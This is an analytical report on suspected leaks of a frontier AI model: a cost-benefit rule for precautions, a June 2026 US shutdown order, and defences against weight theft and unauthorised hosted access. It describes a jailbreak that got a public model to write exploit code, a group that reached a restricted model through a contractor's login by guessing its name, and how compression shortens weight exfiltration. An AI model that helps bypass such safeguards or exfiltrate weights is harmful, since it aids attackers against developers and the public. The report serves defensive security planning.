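Let p be the chance that a state has the model. Let L be the loss that a precaution would avert if the state does have it, and let C be the cost of the precaution, which somebody pays either way. The precaution is worth taking when

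p × L > C.

In other words, p has to be higher than C/L. This table uses invented costs and losses, all in the same unit.

| Precaution | Cost (C) | Loss averted if a state has the model (L) | Worth taking if p is above | Expected loss averted at p = 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patching | 2 | 20 | 10% | 10.6 |
| Shutting the model down for everyone | 50 | 60 | about 83% | 31.8 |

In the earlier worked example, the chance of state access was 53 per cent once investigators had found amateurs inside. At that chance, patching averts an expected loss of 10.6 for a cost of 2, so it is well worth doing. A shutdown would cost 50, more than the 31.8 it would avert, so it is not worth doing.

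Planners can sometimes agree on a precaution without agreeing on the chance that a hostile state has the model. Someone who put it at 15 per cent would patch urgently, and so would David Lindner, who was sure that China had Mythos. They would disagree about the shutdown, so better evidence could change that decision.

The rule also distinguishes between cases that the American rules for lost keys treat alike. If the feared intruder is a state, urgent patching is worth doing at the 18 per cent chance that remained after a poor search of the records, but not at the 1 per cent that remained after a good one.

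Some precautions have benefits even if no state has the model. Suppose patching costs 2 and also keeps out ordinary criminals, a benefit worth 1.5. The expected benefit against hostile states then has to cover only the remaining 0.5, so the probability that a state has the model needs to be only 2.5 per cent, rather than 10 per cent, to justify patching. If keeping out criminals is worth more than 2, defenders should patch even without any suspicion.

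A precaution can pass the test and still be a bad choice if a cheaper one would avert most of the same loss. Suppose the developer could close every suspicious account at a cost of 5 and avert a loss of 45. At a 90 per cent chance of state access, the full shutdown has an expected net benefit of 4, while closing the accounts has one of 35.5. Going from closed accounts to a full shutdown adds 45 to the cost and averts at most another 15, so it isn't worth doing even if planners are certain that a state has access.

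The people who estimate these numbers often have a stake in them. Officials take the blame if a hostile state uses the model, while the developer and its customers pay for a shutdown, so officials may underestimate the cost of a shutdown. A developer with a product to sell is instead tempted to underestimate the chance of state access and the harm it would cause.

### How the kind of leak changes the answer

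A shutdown works only against a state that depends on the developer's servers. If the state has copied the weights, its copy keeps running, so the shutdown averts no loss (L is zero) and isn't worth its cost at any probability. Suppose planners put the chance of state access at 53 per cent but think that a state with access is as likely to have a copy as an account. The chance that a shutdown would help is then 26.5 per cent, and the expected loss it averts falls from 31.8 to 15.9.

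Patching protects the computers that a state might attack, so it helps however the state runs the model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted on a suspicion, which led to a shutdown for everyone. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software.

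On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the US government had apparently never before used export controls against a particular frontier model.

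Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). Anyone estimating the harm from such an order has to consider how the developer will respond as well as what the order requires.

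Government agencies, banks and large firms in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand lost their access without warning. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was also locked out, and mentions negotiations to restore Mythos to spy agencies it does not name. The NSA may have been one of them. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, which suggests that the NSA had been testing some version of it. No agency has publicly confirmed Warner's account.

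By June, defenders had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and allies kept the older Mythos Preview. The shutdown therefore harmed defenders mostly by leaving them with Mythos Preview instead of its successor for a few weeks. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of that harm.

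The government restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations because he had decided that safeguards against its diversion were adequate. The exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline. Customers could use it again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

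### Competing accounts of the motive

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, who saw a copy. Officials and anonymous sources have given other reasons.

| Reason for the order | Who gave it | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile military intelligence services might obtain the models | Lutnick, in the letter | What evidence he had |
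| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | One unnamed person, speaking to Albergotti | Whether it happened, who the group was and how it got in |
| Fable 5 had a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix it | David Sacks, a White House adviser, in a public post | Whether Anthropic refused, and how serious the jailbreak was |
| Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean phone company with alleged ties to China | Unnamed sources, in the Washington Post and Wired | Whether those ties gave anyone in China access |

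The China-linked group and the phone company may be the same organisation. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites Washington Post reporting that Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One of those was the phone company, and Gizmodo concluded that this explained Albergotti's story. Officials were angry enough to consider export controls before they learned of the jailbreak.

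Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House had asked Anthropic in early June to revoke the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately.

If Gizmodo is right, there was no break-in, Anthropic had approved the customer, and the link to China was commercial. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy, but the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom says it has no ties to China. South Korea's other two big operators also denied being the company in question, as The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reported before Wired named anyone. A parent company's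 factories in China are poor evidence that Chinese intelligence used the model, though they might be a reason to check the account's logs.

The order also did nothing about any earlier access of this kind. SK Telecom joined the programme a week before Mythos 5 came out, so it probably had access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. This is consistent with the SK Telecom story, since the request to cut off that customer came earlier. It is some evidence against a separate Chinese intrusion, because officials who knew of one would have had good reason to tell the company where to look, though they might have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source. Nolan's article added to the confusion by reporting that the China-linked group was suspected of using the jailbreak, a connection Albergotti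 had not made.

The jailbreak is the best-documented reason. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about this. Sacks says that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan relays Politico's account that Amodei argued the jailbreak was narrow. Both accounts could accurately describe the same conversations.

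Anthropic objected the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a minor problem. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak gave China nothing it couldn't already get at home, and closing it prevented almost no harm. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results.

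Officials gave little more detail in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. Its account of the hearing contains no evidence of Chinese access and no details of the evaluation. The suspicion that Albergotti reported therefore still rests on one anonymous source, and the SK Telecom story makes an innocent explanation more likely than it seemed in June.

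### The case for the order and the case against

Lutnick did not need to claim that China had the models, because one of the powers he used lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach a hostile military intelligence service. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who criticise much of the order, accept that the public record gives his finding of such a risk some factual basis, because of what the models can reportedly do. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out another argument for the government, that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology with both civilian and military uses.

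The government's case is strongest if the possible loss is very large. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Warner's claim is true, a hostile state could probably do enormous damage with Mythos 5. Suppose a shutdown would do 50 units of harm but prevent 500 if the suspicion is correct. The shutdown would be worth ordering at any chance above 10 per cent that the suspicion is correct, so the government could justify it while admitting that its suspicion was weak.

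Even with a loss that large, officials would need to show that less drastic measures were not enough. Anthropic had already closed SK Telecom's account. In under three weeks, it also trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the jailbreak technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The government could reply that Anthropic built it only because the company had lost its product, and senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation before they issued the order. Public information doesn't settle who was being unreasonable.

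The order was also poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had bypassed safeguards that Fable 5 needed because anyone could use it. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations that were supposed to use it for cybersecurity, so withdrawing it from American defenders did nothing about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued that the approach was probably unsustainable. According to IBTimes UK, she thinks barring foreign nationals from a company's models amounts to stopping its research. Two weeks later the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, and later about 100, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", implying that the order prevented little.

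Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the government. That would do harm in later cases, because planners rely on developers to report a suspected leak before anyone has proof, and a company that expects to lose its newest product within 90 minutes has a reason to investigate quietly first. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, and called it "simply cartoonish". Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

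European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. If allies switch to other suppliers, the harm from the order will continue long after customers got Fable 5 back.

It is also unclear whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order, and the legal argument depends on the difference between weights and access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as releasing technology, but that treating hosted access as a release is "a considerable stretch" because someone who sends a prompt sees only the answer. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such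 use under export control.

The government could answer that foreign companies can use a model's outputs to distil it. The Harvard essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is difficult but possible. Yet the rules don't count it as an export to give the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

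Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of his finding, whether other models had the same abilities, what it would take to restore access, and how much evidence the department requires before it acts. Under the decision rule, the evidence required depends on the harm the order does as well as the danger, but in their twelve questions they never asked whether Lutnick had weighed what defenders would lose.

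Kessler suggested another use for the order at the July hearing. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for releasing new models. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to new models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. These may be real gains, but they have no bearing on whether China had Mythos, and a government that wants them should defend the order as a way to get them.

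### Whether the presumption makes defenders prepare

Some people value the assumption of hostile access mainly because it prompts defenders to act. Schappert (2026) used the April incident this way in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asking readers to imagine what would happen if criminals got into Mythos as a group of enthusiasts had. She argued that Mythos had cut the time defenders have to install a patch from days to a few hours.

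There is a good argument for acting on a suspicion when defenders should take the precautions anyway. Open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of the best closed models in about six months, so a hospital that prepares for a hostile state with Mythos is preparing for a threat it will probably face soon even without a leak. Assuming that the state already has the model only makes the hospital prepare some months earlier, and only the losses averted in those months should count as a benefit of the assumption.

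Urgency also does little to help people who are already working as fast as they can. Schappert cites a Cloud Security Alliance briefing to which more than 250 security leaders contributed. According to the briefing, the hard part is now deciding which flaws matter and repairing those in time, rather than finding flaws. Suppose a team can install ten updates a week and has fifty waiting. Telling the team that China has Mythos makes all fifty feel urgent without showing which ten to install first. A list of the flaws that Mythos finds easily, or money for more staff, would help the team more.

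The same alarm can push governments towards precautions that make defence harder. The officials who worried about Mythos reaching China ended up taking Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to repair software.

### Whether restrictions are pointless after a leak

People who think a hostile state already has a model sometimes conclude that restricting it further is pointless, because defenders would lose the tool and the enemy would keep it. That is roughly right if the weights are on the public internet, as LLaMA's were.

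If the model has leaked to one state, others may still be without it. China's having it, for example, would be no reason to let North Korea have it too. Suppose five adversaries could each do 12 units of damage with the model, and one of them has copied the weights. A restriction that would keep the model from the other four, with drawbacks equal to 5 units of damage, could still avert a loss of up to 48. Assuming for simplicity that they would all get the model or none would, the restriction is worthwhile if the chance of their getting it otherwise is above about 10 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if there had been no leak. If the state with the copy accounted for 40 of the 60 units, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent.

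The argument also fails when the developer can still cut off access. An intruder with an account can't use the model once the account is closed, and a company that has collected a tenth of the answers it needs for distillation can't collect the rest. Anthropic was right to revoke the Discord group's access even if the group had already done what it wanted with the model.

Even a state with a complete copy of a model has only that version. If China had copied Mythos Preview in April, it would not have had Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic would still have had good reason to guard the newer model.

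The experts who wrote to Lutnick made a different argument, that restricting Mythos achieves little because other models are nearly as good. This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Anthropic's tests suggest that the experts were right about the exploit in Amazon's report. But in July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at writing attacks, so a state that had to rely on Chinese models would have had a weaker tool for writing them.

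## Limiting the copying and spread of model weights

A developer cannot recall copied weights, so almost everything it does to keep them from a hostile state has to happen before the theft.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Place on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer stored copies | A thief looking for the worst-guarded copy | An attack on a server that has to hold the weights | From SL2, which keeps weights off laptops |
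| Fewer people with access | Many attempts to recruit staff or steal their logins | A recruit among those who remain | SL3, which should stop insiders |
| Approval by two people | One dishonest employee, or one stolen login | Two people working together, or a flaw in the software | Helps against the insiders of SL3; the SL5 draft demands it |
| Encryption while the model runs | Someone who controls the host computer or taps its cables | On current chips, someone who can probe the memory itself | The SL5 draft demands a stronger form than current chips offer |
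| Dedicated hardware that holds the weights | Most break-ins through ordinary software | Distillation from the model's answers | SL5 |
| Egress limits | Fast copying over the network | A disk that somebody carries out of the building | SL4 and SL5 |

A thief needs only one copy and will take it from the least protected place. Copies are easiest to limit during training, because the weights stay in a few tightly managed clusters. Once the developer sells access to the model, it has to put copies on many machines, which it often rents from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that on rented machines the developer controls its own software but not the cables, the building or the machines of neighbouring customers.

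RAND made it a priority to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, since a foreign intelligence service needs to win over only one of them. Those who keep access need careful vetting, which companies are poorly equipped to do. Ordinary checks cover criminal records and past jobs. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), they cannot show whether someone is open to blackmail over money or in touch with foreign spies. They can also miss a false name. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get American IT jobs.

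If two people have to approve any operation on the weights, one dishonest employee can't steal them alone. A developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock the weights without the other. The rule is practical because few people need to work with the weights directly. It would have been harder to apply to the documents Linwei Ding copied at Google, because he had good reason to open them and companies don't require a second person's approval for every document.

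A developer can encrypt model weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by running the model in a sealed-off part of the hardware that even the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware also produces a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, so the developer can check the program before releasing the weights to it.

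This protection has gaps on the chips now in use. Jain and colleagues explain that Nvidia's version controls who may read a chip's memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, so someone who can attach instruments to the chip might still read them. Decrypting the weights for every calculation would slow the model too much. Even the existing version delays answers by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and most companies run their models without it. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, software that scatters the weights around the memory so that a stolen snapshot is hard to reassemble. They claim only that this makes theft more expensive, and it does not protect against an attacker who has taken over the host computer.

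Gekker and colleagues go further and propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant box that stores the weights, runs the model inside and outputs only its answers. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those do much simpler calculations. A module for a large model would need something close to a full AI chip, and they estimate that production is several years away. Distillation would still be a risk, because others could use the answers to train another model.

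### How much data can leave

The weights of a large model make a very big file, which helps the defender by slowing theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief who sends it out at 1 megabyte a second needs about 23 days.

The thief can shorten the copying time by compressing the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that they made a model of 1.5 billion weights 16 times smaller with little loss of accuracy, although a model of 7 billion weights lost more accuracy even when they compressed it less. If a model of a trillion weights could be compressed by the same factor of 16, its file would shrink to 125 gigabytes and take about 35 hours to copy.

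| Unexplained traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if the file is 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 14 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 145 days |

A developer whose staff review network traffic once a week would probably catch the 23-day theft but could easily miss the 35-hour one. If monitoring has a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing the leak, it has about a 70 per cent chance of catching the 23-day theft before the copy is complete, and about a 7 per cent chance of catching the 35-hour one. Monitoring therefore has to detect a leak within hours, even at one megabyte a second, which is less than two people use to watch high-definition video.

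An alarm can fail, so RAND's higher levels add a cap in hardware that holds even if nobody notices the theft. To set the cap, a developer has to decide how long the copying should take. Let S be the size of the file, k the factor by which a thief might shrink it, and t the time for which the weights need protection. The cap should be no higher than

S / (k × t).

Open-weight models have recently taken about six months to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones, so six months is a reasonable value for t if hacking is the main worry. For a 2-terabyte file that can be compressed by a factor of 16, the cap is then about 8 kilobytes a second. A developer who forgot about compression would set the cap at 127 kilobytes a second, which would let a thief copy the compressed file in 11 days.

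Nobody knows what k is for the largest models. If it were 100, the thief sending 1 megabyte a second would need less than six hours. A developer should leave a wide margin and apply one cap to all the data leaving the protected area, because ten servers with separate caps let out ten times as much.

A cap of eight kilobytes a second is enough for some uses. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, which is about 30 kilobytes. The cap would then serve around 23,000 people, more than enough for a laboratory's own researchers. It would be far too low for a popular product. A hundred million users would receive 3 terabytes of text a day, which is more than the size of the whole uncompressed model. The developer of such a product cannot keep the total low, so it has to look for traffic that its customers' requests do not explain.

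Pictures make it harder to cap outgoing data, since a single one can take up fifty times as much data as a user's daily text. Brown and colleagues suggest producing pictures and speech on other machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send out only text. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could also strip out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or let out only a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside carry it out. They accept that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and call for other controls where that isn't the case.

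Good records of outgoing traffic also help after a suspected leak. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the developer has accounted for all but 5 gigabytes of the data that has left its servers since it trained the model. To fit a full copy into those 5 gigabytes, a thief would have had to compress the weights to 1/400 of their size. The developer could then be fairly confident that nobody took the weights over the network. It would still have to rule out a stolen disk and check any copies on rented machines.

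### What it would take to stop a leading state

Thiergart and colleagues published the first version of their draft in March 2026. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Their main example of a laboratory that would need SL5 is one that is close to automating AI research and whose best models would be worth more for its own work than as products.

Such a laboratory would do its work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the weights of its most capable models in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only software that the laboratory had tested and signed could run in an enclave. Researchers could try out new code on other machines in the isolated network.

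The laboratory would build the rooms to American rules for buildings that hold intelligence secrets, with unbroken walls, shielding against stray radio signals and almost no windows. Nobody could bring in a wireless device. Only staff with the highest of five grades of vetting could enter without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. On links between buildings, it would encrypt data twice, using devices from different manufacturers in case one had a hidden flaw.

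These rules would slow the laboratory's own work. Enclaves in different buildings could not connect directly, so any transfer above the egress limit would have to travel on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They suggest carrying each day's updates from site to site, but call the idea speculative. They also don't give a figure for the egress limit, since it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the laboratory fears.

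Some of the security features the draft calls for do not exist. It requires AI chips that protect their memory even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the CPU for this protection, and the manufacturers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also extract the weights by combining several permitted operations, which current products cannot prevent. Chip designers need years to add such features, so laboratories have to request them long before buying the chips. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can ever vet its staff well enough without government help.

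Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 how long laboratories would need to reach each level.

| Level | Time needed | Earliest date, counting from July 2026 | Who has to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About one year | Mid-2027 | The laboratory |
| SL4 | Two to three years | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | The laboratory |
| SL5 | At least five years | Mid-2031 | The laboratory, with active government support |

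The SL5 draft is more ambitious. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to have it working within six months of that choice. The draft thanks Gekker and two of the agenda's co-authors for their contributions, so the two groups are not rivals. The draft's date is a target, while the agenda's is an estimate and probably the better guide for planners. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team has begun work towards its target by building mock data centres in coordination with leading laboratories.

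The agenda calls for government involvement because only a government can provide guarded sites and counterintelligence, or test a laboratory's defences with the secret methods that hostile states use. A company also has little commercial reason to pay for SL5, as most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 faster. Several people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit if people followed their advice.

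If these estimates are roughly right, no laboratory's defences are good evidence that a leading state failed to take its weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers routinely run operations that SL3 is not meant to stop. Theft is therefore possible whenever a state tries, but this doesn't show that any state has tried.

### What developers claim, and who has checked

Developers seldom say publicly which attackers they could withstand. Anthropic came fairly close in May 2025, when it tightened security for its strongest model at the time. It said it now required two people to approve access to the weights, had begun to limit data leaving its systems, and had designed these measures mainly against sophisticated attackers without state backing. In RAND's terms, this level of security is closer to SL3 than to SL4.

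Other statements describe plans. Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI has called for chips that support confidential computing, that Anthropic has published a joint paper on how to run models that way, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the models with the highest risk. In these statements, no company claims that it could keep out a leading state today. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft warns readers not to take their names as an endorsement.

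No independent body appears to have published an assessment that places a leading laboratory at a particular RAND level, so the public mostly has to rely on what each company says about its own security. Gekker and colleagues say that auditors and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether a company meets a security standard, and that some of the necessary tests depend on future technical breakthroughs. Their estimate that laboratories need another year to reach SL3 is consistent with Thiergart's view in 2025 that most were between SL2 and SL3, but it is a judgement about the industry in general rather than any particular company.

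The agenda suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear power regulation. The American nuclear regulator stationed inspectors permanently at each plant, where they could see how people worked day to day. An inspector at an AI laboratory could check whether the egress limit was switched on, which reading the company's policy would not show.

European law goes further than American law in requiring security. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines they run on. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the code requires extensive cybersecurity measures, but signing it is voluntary.

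A company that signs must list the attackers it means to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects, so the company decides whether to include hostile states. The duty to protect a model sensibly ends once anyone can download a more capable one, because a thief would then gain little from stealing it. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the EU relies too much on companies to regulate themselves and that governments struggle to pay for the technical experts needed to check companies' work.

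### After somebody has a copy

Once a thief has the weights, the developer can try to stop them from spreading and to find out where they came from. The tools for doing so are most effective on copies that people share openly.

Reputable sites usually obey takedown requests, which makes the file harder to find and may keep it from casual users. Meta's requests did not stop the leaked LLaMA weights from spreading. A quick request is more likely to work if a thief has posted the weights in only one place and few people have downloaded them. If a state keeps a copy on its own servers, the developer has no third party to ask to remove it.

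A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights themselves, which the developer can read if it gets hold of a copy. Brown and colleagues used one to record the time and the server a copy came from, and computed it in a tenth of a second. They then trained the marked model further, as a thief might do to change its behaviour, and still recovered the whole message. They did not test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, which a state would certainly make.

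If a marked copy turned up online, the developer would learn which server had leaked and roughly when. It would also know which other models had been on that server. If the mark showed that the thief took the weights in March and they appeared online in October, planners would have to consider that the thief could have sold them to a state during those seven months. But the developer can read the mark only on a copy it has obtained, so it would learn nothing about a copy held by a foreign intelligence agency.

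Sites that host models could check uploads for stolen models before publishing them. The simplest check compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known stolen files, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Checking for a watermark would be more reliable, but the developer would have to trust the site with the means of detecting it. Both checks work only if the thief uses a site that cooperates.

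Cloud providers could look for stolen models on the machines they rent out, which might catch a criminal group that has no chips of its own. Confidential computing makes this harder because it keeps a provider's own staff from seeing what a customer runs. It can protect a developer's weights on a rented machine, but it would protect a thief's copy equally well. The provider can still ask customers who they are and why they need so many chips, though an intelligence agency could avoid these questions by using its own chips.

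Limits on chip sales affect a state even if it keeps its copy secret, because it needs chips to run the model. Since a few dozen chips can be enough to run one copy, the limits mainly restrict how widely the state can use the model. They can therefore reduce the harm from a theft, but they are no reason to think that the state doesn't have a copy.

Governments could also threaten to punish theft. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the United States decide in advance how it would respond if a state stole weights, for example with sanctions, and make some of this public. The threat might deter theft, and it might also deter a state that already had a copy from sharing it with allies, since each new holder would make discovery more likely. But Gekker and colleagues concede that the American government can often identify an attacker without being able to prove it in public. Proof would be especially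 hard to find if the thief never posted the weights, rented a server or let anyone outside one agency use them.

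## Limiting and detecting unauthorised use of a hosted model

Developers have far more control over a hosted model than over copied weights, yet the Discord group used Mythos for about two weeks or more. Public accounts don't describe how Anthropic set up the contractor's system, so judging which control was missing requires some inference.

### Checking who the user is

When a customer opens an account, a developer can ask for identity documents and a payment card. It can also check whether the internet address of each request is in a country it serves. These checks would probably have made no difference in the Mythos case, because the group relied on a contractor who was authorised to use Anthropic's systems.

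Location and identity checks are also weak against anyone willing to pay a middleman. An internet address shows only where the last computer in a chain is, so a request relayed from Beijing through a proxy in Ohio appears to come from Ohio. A reseller can open accounts that pass the checks and then sell the use of them, so the developer has verified the reseller but knows nothing about the reseller's customers. Some services that relay requests to many models also hide details about the user automatically, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in an April memo that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

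A bought identity passes a document check because the document is genuine, although it belongs to someone else. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, warned that hackers were already buying American identities on the black market to reach restricted AI models, along with tools for getting round safeguards. IBTimes UK reported her warning in an article on the June order that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, but gave no figures, so the size of this trade is unclear. If Kaiser is right, a nationality rule mostly keeps out foreigners who obey it, and an intelligence agency could afford to get round it.

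If a developer limits access to a short list of approved organisations, each organisation can tell the developer which of its employees need the model. This makes it harder to gain access with a bought identity, because an impostor would first have to get a job at one of those organisations. It does not prevent misuse by an employee whom a state has recruited.

### Logins and contractors' systems

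The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the login of the member who worked as a contractor. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), security specialist Jeff Brown blamed "shared credentials", among other things, and called the breach almost disappointingly ordinary.

If a login works only with a physical security key or on one registered laptop, its owner can't pass it to friends in a chat message. The contractor could still have typed in the group's requests, but the records would have linked them to one accountable person. Summer Fowler, another of the specialists IANS quoted, recommended logins that expire quickly. With those, the group would have needed the contractor's help repeatedly to keep using Mythos for weeks.

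Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* reports that Anthropic said the contractor's environment was already isolated from the systems that serve paying customers. As far as Anthropic could tell, the group never got out of that environment, but it didn't need to, because it could reach Mythos from inside. Diana Kelley of Noma Security described the breach to Alger as "a boundary failure between trusted environments".

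Contractors who evaluate unreleased models need access to some of them, but a developer could give each project its own environment containing only the model under evaluation. This would have stopped the group unless its contractor was assigned to work on Mythos. That seems unlikely, because someone with that assignment wouldn't have needed to guess where the model was.

### What each account may do

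Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said the group got in "by just changing a model name". Fry was relaying press reports. If they are accurate, Anthropic's servers checked that the account was valid but not that it was approved for Mythos.

A list of permitted models attached to each account would then have blocked the group's first request on 7 April, however well the group had guessed. It would also have blocked requests to the other unreleased models the group claimed to have used. Of the controls a user meets, this is the most likely to have prevented the incident, and it's cheap. A cap on the number of requests would have been much less effective, since a few people building simple websites would probably have stayed under it. Caps are more useful against someone collecting millions of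 answers for distillation.

Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio told Alger that access rules are only policies, and that policies fail. He recommended planting decoys inside a network so that an intruder's movements set off alarms. A developer could detect people guessing model names by setting up plausible names for models that don't exist. No approved user would have a reason to request one, so a single request would be worth investigating. The Discord group might well have tried a few wrong names before finding the right one.

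### Logging, and Williams's criticism

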